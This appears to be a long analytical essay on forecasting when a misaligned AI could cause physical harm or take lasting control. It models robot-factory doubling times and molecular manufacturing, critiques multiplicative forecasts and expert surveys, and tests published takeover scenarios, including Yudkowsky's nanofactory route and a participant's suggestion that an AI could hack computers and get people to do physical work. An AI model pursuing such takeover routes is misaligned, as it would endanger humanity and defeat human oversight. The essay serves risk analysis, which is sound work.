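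The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI could speed up thinking 100 times or more, but weak evidence that it could speed up experiments even tenfold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar distinction in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They list this year's advances in mathematics and software, but caution that even AI far beyond human level might not be able to reshape matter at will with nanobots.

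MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment by assuming that a century of progress would take ten times as much thinking as it otherwise would. This works only if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, which the two sides dispute. If some experiments are unavoidable, development will take at least as long as those experiments, however much extra thinking is done.

A forecaster who expects molecular manufacturing within months of capable AI has to believe AI could skip nearly all the experiments. No laboratory result so far supports that, although every result comes from people or from AI well short of superintelligence. A delay of several years is easier to defend if the technology is feasible and the AI has good laboratories. Forecasting an 80-year delay means assuming AI would make almost no difference, which is hard to believe after what it has done in mathematics.

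### Epoch AI's proposal

In July 2026 Epoch AI suggested a way to replace such broad judgements with engineering estimates. The first step is to choose one technology and define it exactly. Its example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. The second is to fix the assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each needs and what equipment they can operate. The third is to estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

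Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do by first considering a case that is easier to model, a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If they could develop molecular manufacturing within a few years, then a billion smarter AIs could too. If they could not, the analysis would at least show which step stopped them, and people could argue about whether greater intelligence would help with it.

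Epoch AI knew of only one public example of the proposed work, Damon Binder's design for cheap solar power, and nobody appears to have published an estimate for molecular manufacturing since. Binder's example is only partial because it calculates how fast solar equipment could multiply after decades of engineering progress, but not how quickly AI could make that progress.

A forecaster might start by defining the goal of molecular manufacturing as a machine that makes its own mass in three days, and by assuming a million expert-level AIs with full use of ordinary laboratories. The forecaster would then divide the engineering into stages, such as developing a set of reliable reactions, a working part, a machine made of such parts, and a machine that can build another. For each stage, the forecaster would estimate how many rounds of experiments must be done in sequence because each depends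 on the result of the last.

If developing molecular manufacturing took four stages of 50 experimental rounds each, and each round took a week, the experiments would take nearly four years. If better predictions halved the number of rounds and better equipment cut each round to two days, they would take less than seven months. These numbers are invented, but chemists and microscope builders could replace them with better estimates. Anyone who expects molecular manufacturing within days would then have to explain which rounds an AI could skip.

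## Calculating how far the date moves when an assumption changes

A forecaster has to combine the estimates for robots, industry and molecular manufacturing to get a date. The model here is an illustration with round, invented inputs. It assumes that capable AI arrives at the start of 2030 and that the endpoint requires machines to replace most of the people an AI depends on. An AI that could do harm with existing weapons or infrastructure would not have to wait for those machines, so a date like Ruth's would depend on when capable AI arrives but not on the figures for robots or molecular manufacturing.

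### How long the robots take

For the robot route:

delay = start-up lag + doubling time × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start)

The logarithm counts how many times the stock of robots has to double. If 5 million capable robots exist when the AI arrives and it needs 50 million, the stock has to grow tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings. If it needs a billion, the stock has to grow two hundredfold, which takes 7.6. With no start-up lag, the delays are:

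| Doubling time | 50 million robots needed | 1 billion robots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 15.3 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 7.6 years |
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |

Forethought's main estimate of the doubling time for automated factories is one year. It estimates a payback time of five months for a single robot, but considers that too fast a doubling time for the whole stock. A doubling time of two years has the most precedent. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about that fast when people wanted them. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, and at that pace it would take twenty years to grow tenfold.

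The delay is proportional to the doubling time but depends only on the logarithm of the number of robots needed. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to two years multiplies the delay by 4.8. Raising the requirement twentyfold, from 50 million robots to a billion, multiplies the delay by only 2.3. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study how fast factories can multiply before working out exactly how many robots an AI needs.

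A large enough error in the number of workers each robot replaces still moves the date. Under different assumptions about speed, breakdowns and working hours, the same 6 million humanoids could do the work of 11 million people or of 900,000. That twelvefold difference is 3.6 doublings, more than the tenfold expansion from 5 million to 50 million. A forecaster who counts every robot as one worker could easily get the date wrong by several years.

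A start-up lag adds its full length to the delay whatever the doubling time, so it makes the largest proportional difference in fast scenarios. If the first new factories take a year to build, a delay of 1.4 years becomes 2.4, about 70% longer, while a delay of 6.6 years becomes 7.6, 15% longer.

### Adding learning

The table assumes that robots never get easier to make. If the growth rate instead doubles every time the stock has doubled k times, then n doublings take:

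time = d × (k ÷ ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−n/k))

Here d is the initial doubling time, and ln 2 is about 0.693. If d is one year, tenfold growth takes 3.3 years without learning, 2.3 years if k is 3 (the figure for the economy as a whole), and 1.3 years if k is 1.

This formula assumes that the growth rate improves smoothly. If the rate instead stayed constant for three doublings and then jumped, tenfold growth would take 3.2 years, because the expansion would be nearly over before the first jump. Learning can therefore shorten a small expansion by a year or by almost nothing, depending on whether engineers can improve the factories while building them.

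Learning makes the date depend even less on the number of robots required. With smooth improvement and k at 3, reaching a billion robots takes 3.6 years, only 1.3 years longer than reaching 50 million. As the required number grows, the time approaches 4.3 years, which would mean infinitely many robots in a finite time. Energy supply or construction time would stop the growth rate from rising long before then, so using the formula for a very large expansion also requires a minimum doubling time.

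### Adding molecular manufacturing

An AI would use whichever route opened first, so the delay is the shorter of the two routes' delays. Estimates of the probability that advanced nanotechnology is feasible ranged from 20% to 70%. If it is feasible, we assume a 5% to 50% chance that capable AI would have it ready within a year. Multiplying these ranges gives an overall chance of 1% to 35%. The upper end requires an AI that can skip nearly all the experiments.

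To see what this does to a forecast, the robot delay needs a spread as well as a central value. Let its median be 3.3 years, with a 10% chance that it is under 1.4 years and a 10% chance that it is over 7.9. If the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, there is a 4% chance that robots alone would be enough within a year. If the two routes are also independent, and molecular manufacturing either arrives within a year or comes too late to matter, the results are:

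| Chance that molecular manufacturing is ready within a year | Chance that either route is ready within a year | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 3.3 years |
| 1% | 5% | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 14% | 3.0 years |
| 35% | 38% | 2.0 years |

A 10% chance of fast molecular manufacturing more than triples the risk in the first year but brings the median forward by less than four months. At 35%, the first-year risk is more than nine times as high, but the median falls by only about 40%. The median would drop below one year only if the chance reached about 48%.

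Two forecasters can therefore have nearly the same median but disagree greatly about the risk in the first year. The dispute about nanotechnology matters a lot when deciding which safeguards must be ready before capable AI arrives, because that decision depends on the first-year risk. Better estimates of the doubling time would be more useful for judging whether society will probably have two years or six to adapt.

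The independence assumption probably overstates the effect somewhat. An AI that was very good at molecular engineering would probably also be good at designing robot factories, so in some of the cases where molecular manufacturing arrived early, robots would have arrived early anyway.

### If capable AI arrives later

With a one-year doubling time, capable AI arriving in 2030 would have its 50 million robots in 2033.3, or roughly April 2033. A five-year delay in capable AI would delay the harm date by the full five years, to 2038.3, only if nobody built more robots in the meantime.

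If companies double the stock every year with or without capable AI, the 5 million robots of 2030 become 160 million by 2035. Capable AI arriving in 2035 would then have more than the 50 million robots required, so the harm date would be 2035, only 1.7 years later than before. If capable AI came in 2032, the harm date would stay at 2033.3, when the stock reaches 50 million.

The result depends on how fast the stock grows before capable AI arrives. The next table assumes in every case that the stock doubles each year after that.

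| Doubling time before capable AI | Robots in 2035 | Harm date if AI arrives in 2035 | Shift from 2033.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 5 million | 2038.3 | 5 years |
| 6 years | 9 million | 2037.5 | 4.2 years |
| 2 years | 28 million | 2035.8 | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 160 million | 2035 | 1.7 years |

When Omar heard that capable AI would come in 2028 instead of 2030, he moved his date two years earlier. That made sense only if his thirty-year delay was fixed. If part of the delay was time for companies to build robots that they would build anyway, he should have moved the date by less.

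Physical progress can also affect when capable AI arrives. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* reports that in January 2026, one forecaster using the AI Futures Model had a median of January 2035 for AI that outperforms the best human experts. That was a year and a half earlier than the model's output, because the model left out automated research on hardware and automation of the wider economy. Faster robot growth could therefore bring both the AI and the harm forward, and a forecaster who changed only the physical delay would miss the change in the AI date.

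### A forecast with ten factors

The same test can be applied to a forecast that multiplies many premises, to show which ones affect the result most. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. This definition includes manual work, so the forecast covers part of the physical delay as well as the arrival of capable AI.

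The forecast breaks the outcome into ten events and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The last column of the table gives the overall probability if one event were certain and the other nine probabilities were unchanged.

| Event | Their estimate | Overall chance if certain |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 0.7% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 1.0% |
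| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 2.5% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in quantity | 60% | 0.7% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 0.9% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.6% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.4% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
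| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |
| All ten | 0.4% | |

Treating both robots and chips-and-power as certain raises the overall chance from 0.4% to 1.4%. Treating the first three events as certain instead raises it to 10.4%. So most of the doubt in the 2023 estimate came from software and the cost of running it, even though the paper's definition required robots.

A factor can equal 1 because the event is nearly certain or because the endpoint doesn't require it. Someone forecasting a takeover that relied on human workers could leave out mass-produced robots. They could probably leave out the $25 price too, since an AI seizing power would not have to undercut anyone's wages. Quoting the 0.4% as the chance of catastrophe confuses two different endpoints.

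The 2043 estimate also covers only the early tail of the possible dates. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer put the chance by 2100 at 41%, and Sanders guessed 3% by 2053, about seven times the figure for 2043. With a fixed deadline, a delay of two or three years can count as complete failure. For example, Sanders thought that losing the Taiwanese chip-maker TSMC would set progress back by a handful of years, which would greatly affect a forecast for 2043 but have very little effect on one for 2100.

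### Why long products come out low

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned that their own method, multiplying ten probabilities, is "almost fated to produce low odds". They named two mistakes to avoid: overlooking alternative paths and failing to update each estimate to assume the earlier steps had succeeded. They thought they had avoided both, and invited readers to put in their own numbers.

Small errors in the same direction compound. Raising each of the ten estimates by ten percentage points, capped at 100%, increases the result almost sixfold, from 0.4% to 2.3%. Yet few people could justify an estimate of 60% rather than 70% for an event twenty years away.

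*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Yudkowsky, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and put his chance at 2%, but Trump won. Yudkowsky's main explanation was that people estimate the later stages using their current beliefs. If Trump had already survived four stages, Silver's picture of the voters would have been wrong in some way, and the fifth stage should have looked much easier.

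If factories have learned to make cheap, reliable robots by the million, those robots can probably also help build chip plants and power stations. A forecaster who assumes today's conditions when estimating chip production will therefore set that factor too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their figure for chips and power for this reason, but it is hard to be consistent across factors. They gave war a 30% chance of derailing progress, largely because of Taiwan's role in making chips. A critic pointed out that if companies had already expanded chip production massively, much of it would be outside Taiwan. Sanders agreed that the estimate might have relied too much on where factories are now.

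Paul Christiano made a different objection in the discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the version of the forecast posted on an online forum. He thought the forecast required success in several areas where a big success in one could make up for failure in another. Very efficient software, for example, could make up for expensive chips. He compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives one in 32 instead of one half. He also argued that if manual work proved unusually hard to automate, AI would probably automate research first and then use it to solve the robot problem.

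Sanders replied that the estimates were conditional and already allowed for such links. This answers only the arithmetical part of the objection, because a conditional estimate for step four still leaves out scenarios that don't require step three. Sanders did concede to another critic that the forecast had five factors for events that might derail progress and none for events that might speed it up, such as an arms race. Sanders wrote that including the latter would give much higher numbers.

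Multiplication can still be useful. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply to Yudkowsky, Jeff Kaufman argues that two examples are too few to establish a fallacy. Businesses routinely multiply the shares of customers who complete each step towards a purchase, and Kaufman says this works better than guessing the overall share. But those businesses have observed thousands of customers at each step, whereas forecasters have no past case of a world automating its economy.

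*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that adding up alternative routes can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If a forecaster lists ten independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the right figure for each is 2%, that chance is 18%. The model with robots and molecular manufacturing has only two routes, but it would be easy to keep adding exotic ones until early harm looked likely.

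### What has happened since 2023

The software premises now look the least accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions of the best AI scores of 2025 on five tests related to AI research with the actual results. The forecasters expected large gains, and the results matched or beat their median prediction on four of the five tests. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% at the time of the forecast to 40.7%, close to the median prediction of 40%. Several forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so a 60% chance of having the right algorithms by 2043 looks low.

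Work in the real world is harder to judge. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI managers run an actual café and shop, handling staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with such complex jobs, and how to interpret that gap is among the biggest open questions in the field. This is relevant to the premise that AI can learn faster than humans. Sanders expected slow, expensive feedback from the physical world to hold learning back, as it had for self-driving cars. A language model has painted with a robot arm without special training, which is some evidence against that, though mistakes matter much less in a painting than in a child's swimming lesson, Sanders's own example of a hard case.

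The 16% for running costs was based on a very high estimate of the human brain's computing power. Christiano objected that AI had already matched human vision with millions of times less computing than that estimate implied. Damon Binder more recently estimated that each AI worker would need about $3,300 of computing equipment, which comes to less than 15 cents an hour if the equipment runs day and night for three years. Even if each worker needed a hundred times as much, the equipment would cost less than $15 an hour. Electricity and the robot's body would be extra, and Binder's figure is very uncertain, but 16% now seems much too pessimistic.

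The evidence on robots is more mixed. Sanders argued in 2023 that robot bodies must be inadequate, because plenty of people around the world would steer one for a dollar an hour and almost nobody was hiring them. Chinese training centres now pay people to steer humanoids, but to collect data rather than do useful work, so the argument still partly holds. Robot hands have improved a great deal since 2023. Nobody has yet tried to expand the supply of chips and power together on the scale the forecast assumed.

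China has not invaded Taiwan, but this is weak evidence because only three and a half of the twenty years have passed. If a 30% risk of such a war were spread evenly over the whole period, getting this far without one would raise the chance of avoiding it from 70% to about 75%.

These changes make the physical premises more important. If someone now gives the algorithms a 95% probability, gives fast learning and low running costs 80% each, and leaves the other seven factors alone, the overall chance by 2043 is 6%. Treating robots, chips and power as certain raises it to 23%. That is an increase of 17 percentage points, compared with one point for the same change in the original forecast.

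## Reading expert surveys and forecasting markets

Researchers have asked thousands of people when AI will match humans and how likely it is to wipe out humanity, but they have rarely asked what physical means the AI would use. Readers usually have to infer the physical assumption behind a survey number from the definitions in the question or from differences between answers.

### Every task and every job

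Readers can easily infer a physical assumption that the largest survey of AI researchers doesn't make. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They asked one group when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked another group the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

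An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) should be close together. Grace and colleagues list several possible explanations for the 69-year gap. One is that respondents may have thought about physical manipulation only when the question mentioned occupations. Since other explanations are possible, the gap can't simply be read as the expected delay between thinking machines and robots.

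Other answers in the survey count against that reading. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. Management and the arts came next. Some healthcare jobs need skilled hands, but no category of manual trades made the top five. Respondents who were asked about manual tasks gave early dates. They thought AI would more likely than not be able to fold laundry within ten years and wire a new house within 17 years (by about 2040).

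The gap between the tasks and occupations forecasts may come from how the questions were asked. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to. For a 50% chance, the gap was 77 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in 2022. For a 10% chance, it was only ten years in 2023. None of these figures is a usable estimate of the physical delay.

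The format of the question strongly affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a capability had an even chance of arriving, and the other half gave the chance that it would arrive by fixed years. For machines that can do every task, answers in the first format implied an even chance in 17 years, and answers in the second implied 34 years.

The 2047 date makes one physical assumption, that machines with bodies good enough for work such as wiring houses will exist by then, because "every task" includes such work. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could manage it within a year of deciding to. A forecaster who starts from 2047 still has to add the time needed to build millions of robots.

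These answers date from October 2023, although PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* presented the survey as new when a journal later published it. Some now look wrong. Respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but within three years an OpenAI model had written hundreds of manuscripts on open problems. This is a reason to expect capable AI sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI could do physical work such as an electrician's.

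### What counts as human-level AI

Other surveys use different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey whose threshold required machines to do more than 90% of the tasks in an American database of occupations better than the typical paid worker. The database includes manual work, but machines could meet the threshold while people still did the hardest tenth of the tasks. If that tenth included repairs at mines and power stations, an AI that met the threshold would still need people everywhere Lee expects them to remain.

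*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project that surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute organises it and also recruits superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026 for a definition of AGI that excludes all manual work.

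| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Manual work included? | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Every task | Yes | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Every occupation | Yes | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Only the 2047 date requires robots, so its closeness to the panel's 2050 date does not show that the two groups of experts agree. Someone using the panel's date to forecast physical harm has to add the whole physical delay. The panel answered questions about robotics in a separate wave, so its AGI date does not indicate how long experts think the robots would take.

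The panel's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A 50% chance under that condition is a 40% chance overall, so the unconditional chance does not reach 50% until about 2057.

The question was also whether most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from whether it does. Similar wording led the Forecasting Research Institute to misreport another of the panel's results. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to say that it was.

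### What the extinction numbers assume

Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction, giving each group of respondents one of three wordings. The median probability was 5% for future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and also 5% when they added "within the next 100 years". It was 10% when they asked about people's inability to control AI causing this outcome, even though that is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it.

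All three wordings combine extinction with loss of control, so the answers cannot be used to date either one.

Comparing two answers from the same group is more informative. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated catastrophic risks for several months. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Both groups also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

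Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of mass death gives a rough idea of how hard people think it would be to kill the survivors. The table also includes a smaller study from 2023, in which mass death meant the deaths of more than 60% of humanity and the extinction question also covered a permanent collapse of civilisation.

| Group | Mass death by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of mass death |
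|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 1% | 0.12% | 12% |
| Concerned participants, 2023 | 32% | 20% | 63% |

The concerned participants evidently thought that an AI able to kill most people could usually kill the rest, while the sceptics thought it usually could not. Small differences between these ratios mean little, because they are ratios of group medians and a slow extinction might involve no sudden mass death, but the gap between 12% and 63% is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

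An older survey suggests the same assumption as the concerned group's. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed experts at Oxford. Hadshar quotes their figures as 5% for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and 5% for it causing extinction. Taken literally, the answers imply no chance of a disaster that kills a billion people without causing extinction.

The tournament teams also wrote down their reasons. Those who saw a plausible route to extinction mentioned nanobots, biological and nuclear weapons, and attacks on supply chains. Those who saw no such route cited the logistics and the millions of people in remote places that an AI would have little reason to reach. Hadshar's list of mechanisms includes nanobots but not robots.

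After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as large, so this assumption removes much of the doubt about whether robots could do physical work. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and extending the deadline to 2200 raised it to 3%. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6% for 2100, and to 7% for 2200.

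Even with AI that can do everyone's job, superforecasters placed most of the danger at least thirty years after its arrival, while experts placed most of it sooner. The survey does not show how much of this large difference comes from assumptions about physical capability, because a superforecaster might expect AI to behave well for a century and then start causing harm.

Nobody can yet say which group to believe. For questions beyond 2030, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates than the rest, but superforecasters had an advantage because many of them know how other superforecasters think. Recent accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well at predicting AI progress in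 2025.

### Did robots or nanotechnology divide the two camps?

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about extinction from AI and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, the median estimate for the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group.

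The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* lists four main sources of disagreement between the camps: how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often it would develop goals that lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

Physical means came up in the first and third of these. Some sceptics argued that an AI would need big advances in robotics to cause extinction, which they thought unlikely by 2100. They also doubted that AI would develop advanced nanotechnology in time. One concerned participant replied that an AI could wipe out humans even if it were worse than them at moving around, by hacking computers and getting laboratories or people to do the physical work. Another expected something like an industrial explosion before the AI could cause a catastrophe, with economic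 growth rising from 15% a year to more than 100%.

Rosenberg and colleagues then asked how the participants' estimates would change if particular events happened. Three of the questions bear on physical means:

| Event | Concerned group's risk if it happens | If it does not | Sceptics' risk if it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specified advance in AI robotics by 2030 | 25% | 20% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
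| Progress by 2030 towards technologies that could cause extinction | 25% | 25% | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 26% | 19.75% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how sensitive forecasts of AI catastrophe are to a physical assumption. The forecasts were not very sensitive to the assumption about robotics. The camps would be about 25 percentage points apart if the advance happened and 20 if it did not, and nine of the 11 sceptics would not change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether the advance happened would remove about 3% of the disagreement between a typical pair from opposite camps. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, and even learning the answer to that would remove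 only about 5%.

The sceptics' estimate was four times as high if technologies capable of killing everyone were on the way, while the concerned group's median did not change. This fits the earlier ratios. The concerned participants seem to have assumed that an advanced AI would find a way regardless of what people had already invented.

Five of the 11 concerned participants thought explosive growth would mean more risk. The other six thought it would mean less, some because they thought such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

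All these estimates have a deadline of 2100, which hides most physical delays, so they don't establish that robots hardly matter. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2040 and then learns that robots will take ten years longer can move the date to 2050 without changing their estimate of the chance by 2100. The robotics question covered only the years to 2030, and only five concerned participants answered it. For the case where an event did not happen, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated participants' estimates from their other answers instead of asking for them directly.

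Answers to two other questions in the study suggest a much longer delay. The sceptics' median probability that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

In follow-up calls, sceptics said that AI would probably develop physical abilities more slowly than mental ones, and that it would need physical abilities to gain power over resources. This is close to Lee's position. The sceptics also expected a long tail of tasks that need people, a shortage of training data, and decisions not to deploy powerful AI widely. Physical delay therefore accounts for part of the 405-year gap between the medians, but nobody asked how much the gap would shrink if good robots were already plentiful.

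### Direct forecasts of nanotechnology

A few forecasting sites have hosted questions about nanotechnology, and the forecasts are much higher than the researcher's guess of 4% to 5% for advanced nanotechnology by 2040. In December 2024, the Metaculus question *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* had estimates of 24% by 2030, 56% by 2040 and 77% by 2050. In February 2026, the Manifold question *Will a complex nanoscale self-replicating assembler be developed before 2040?* stood at 53%.

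Much of the difference comes from how each question defines its milestone. A convincing demonstration could count as "proven feasible" decades before anyone has a useful factory. CBN Nano Technologies' experiments with carbon and silicon might persuade some people that feasibility has nearly been proven.

The Manifold question is more precise but requires surprisingly little. The device must be artificial, consist mostly of parts between 1 and 100 nanometres across, and copy itself with at least 99% accuracy within 72 hours. It needs only 1,000 non-hydrogen atoms, about as many as a small protein has, and ten kinds of component. The parts may resemble those in living things. One commenter asked why existing systems of self-copying RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, would not already qualify.

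The 72 hours happen to match the three days allowed for the "consequential" level of molecular manufacturing, but a device that made only copies of itself could settle the Manifold question. Someone could reasonably assign a 53% probability to such a device and 5% to a nanofactory.

Assumptions about AI explain only some of the rest. Even if transformative AI were certain by 2040, the researcher's other numbers would imply only about 20%. To reach 53% for the same technology, a forecaster would also have to be far more optimistic about the physics or about how fast AI could do the engineering. Neither site asked people to state their assumptions about AI.

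The numbers also reflect very little participation. Only 19 people had contributed to the Metaculus estimate. Total trading on Manifold was about 1,400 units of its play money, and the site gives each newcomer 1,000. One enthusiast could move such a market a long way, and a trader who thought the price was wrong would have to wait until 2040 for a small reward.

Having more forecasters does not solve the problem when the deadline is very distant. In February 2025, the 175 forecasters on a question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) collectively estimated a 3% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurred, nanotechnology would be the cause. Metaculus plans to settle the question in 2101, when few of them will be alive to receive points for accuracy. The estimate is also hard to apply to AI forecasts because the question allows only one cause. If a misaligned AI killed people with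 nanoscale machines, many forecasters would name the AI as the cause, so a low estimate for nanotechnology does not mean they think an AI would not use it.

### Questions a better survey would ask

No published survey appears to measure how far the date of harm would move if a physical assumption changed. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a March 2026 study on another subject with a suitable design. Economists forecast the share of American adults in the workforce under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Their forecasts for 2050 were 59.2%, 57% and 55%, compared with 62.6% in 2025. Changing the assumption from slow to rapid progress therefore lowers the central forecast by about four percentage points. These economists expect more than half of adults to be in the workforce even after rapid progress, so they presumably do not expect machines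 to have taken over nearly all work.

A survey about physical harm could begin by asking everyone to suppose that in January 2030 AI can do all the cognitive work of skilled humans at an affordable price. It would describe the robots and factories that exist on that date, then ask:

- In what year could a misaligned AI first kill a million people? In what year could it take lasting control, and in what year could it keep running and multiplying without any humans?
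- In what year will there be enough robots to replace most of the workers in power stations, mines and chip plants?
- In what year will someone build a machine that makes its own mass in three days and can also make a wide range of other products, or is that impossible?
- How would each date for harm change if molecular manufacturing were impossible?
- How would each date change if the number of robots doubled every two years instead of every year?
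- How would each date change if nobody would do physical work for the AI?

The same people would have to answer both versions of each question. If one group gave dates with molecular manufacturing and another without it, a gap between the medians might only reflect who was in each group. The gap between tasks and occupations shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The organisers should also accept "never" as an answer and try more than one question format, because the format alone moved the AI researchers' date by 17 years.

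Suppose a respondent expects AI to be able to take lasting control in 2032 and to be self-sufficient in 2036. When told that molecular manufacturing is impossible, the respondent keeps the first date but moves the second seven years later, to 2043. A few hundred pairs of answers like these would show which disputes about physical capabilities lead forecasters to different dates.

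## Checking takeover scenarios for their physical assumptions

A published takeover scenario usually reveals more about physical means than a survey answer, because its author has to describe what the AI does in the world. A reader can test the description with four questions:

- Which physical means does the AI use?
- How long does the scenario allow for each one?
- What supports that length of time: an experiment, a calculation, a historical case or nothing?
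- If the means were unavailable, would the AI still reach the same endpoint?

The answer to the last question can be different for lasting control and for extinction.

### Scenarios that begin with nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky described his best-known scenario in a long 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In it, an AI with an internet connection buys custom biological materials and gets an unsuspecting person to do a little laboratory work. This produces a crude nanofactory, which builds better machines. Those machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.

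Yudkowsky gives no timetable. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, estimates a few weeks for the first materials and a few days for the first round of copying. The support for such speed is theoretical. Yudkowsky relies on published designs for nanoscale machines and on AlphaFold's success with proteins, but nobody has built a working part for a nanofactory by mechanosynthesis. He also writes that an AI could not learn nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, so its skill would have to carry over from other training. He makes this point to show why alignment is hard, but it also means his AI has to succeed after very few trials.

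He calls the scenario a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and would probably find something better. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critique by a computational physicist, disputes that label. A lower bound is useful only if we know it can be achieved, and nobody has yet shown that this one can. If the chance that cheap, productive nanofactories are feasible is 5% to 25%, as one researcher guessed, the scenario is more likely than not to overstate what an AI could do by this route.

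After the critique appeared, Yudkowsky said he had mostly stopped writing about "diamondoid" bacteria and now wrote about "covalently bonded" ones (covalent bonds form when atoms share electrons). He explained that the old word made people worry that no one knew how to build diamond atom by atom. The physicist replied that ordinary bacteria are already full of covalent bonds, so the new term does not describe a new kind of machine. Yudkowsky answered that critics had misread his remarks about bonds. He has also cited algae, which are tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and argued that a superintelligence could adapt their machinery to make something tougher.

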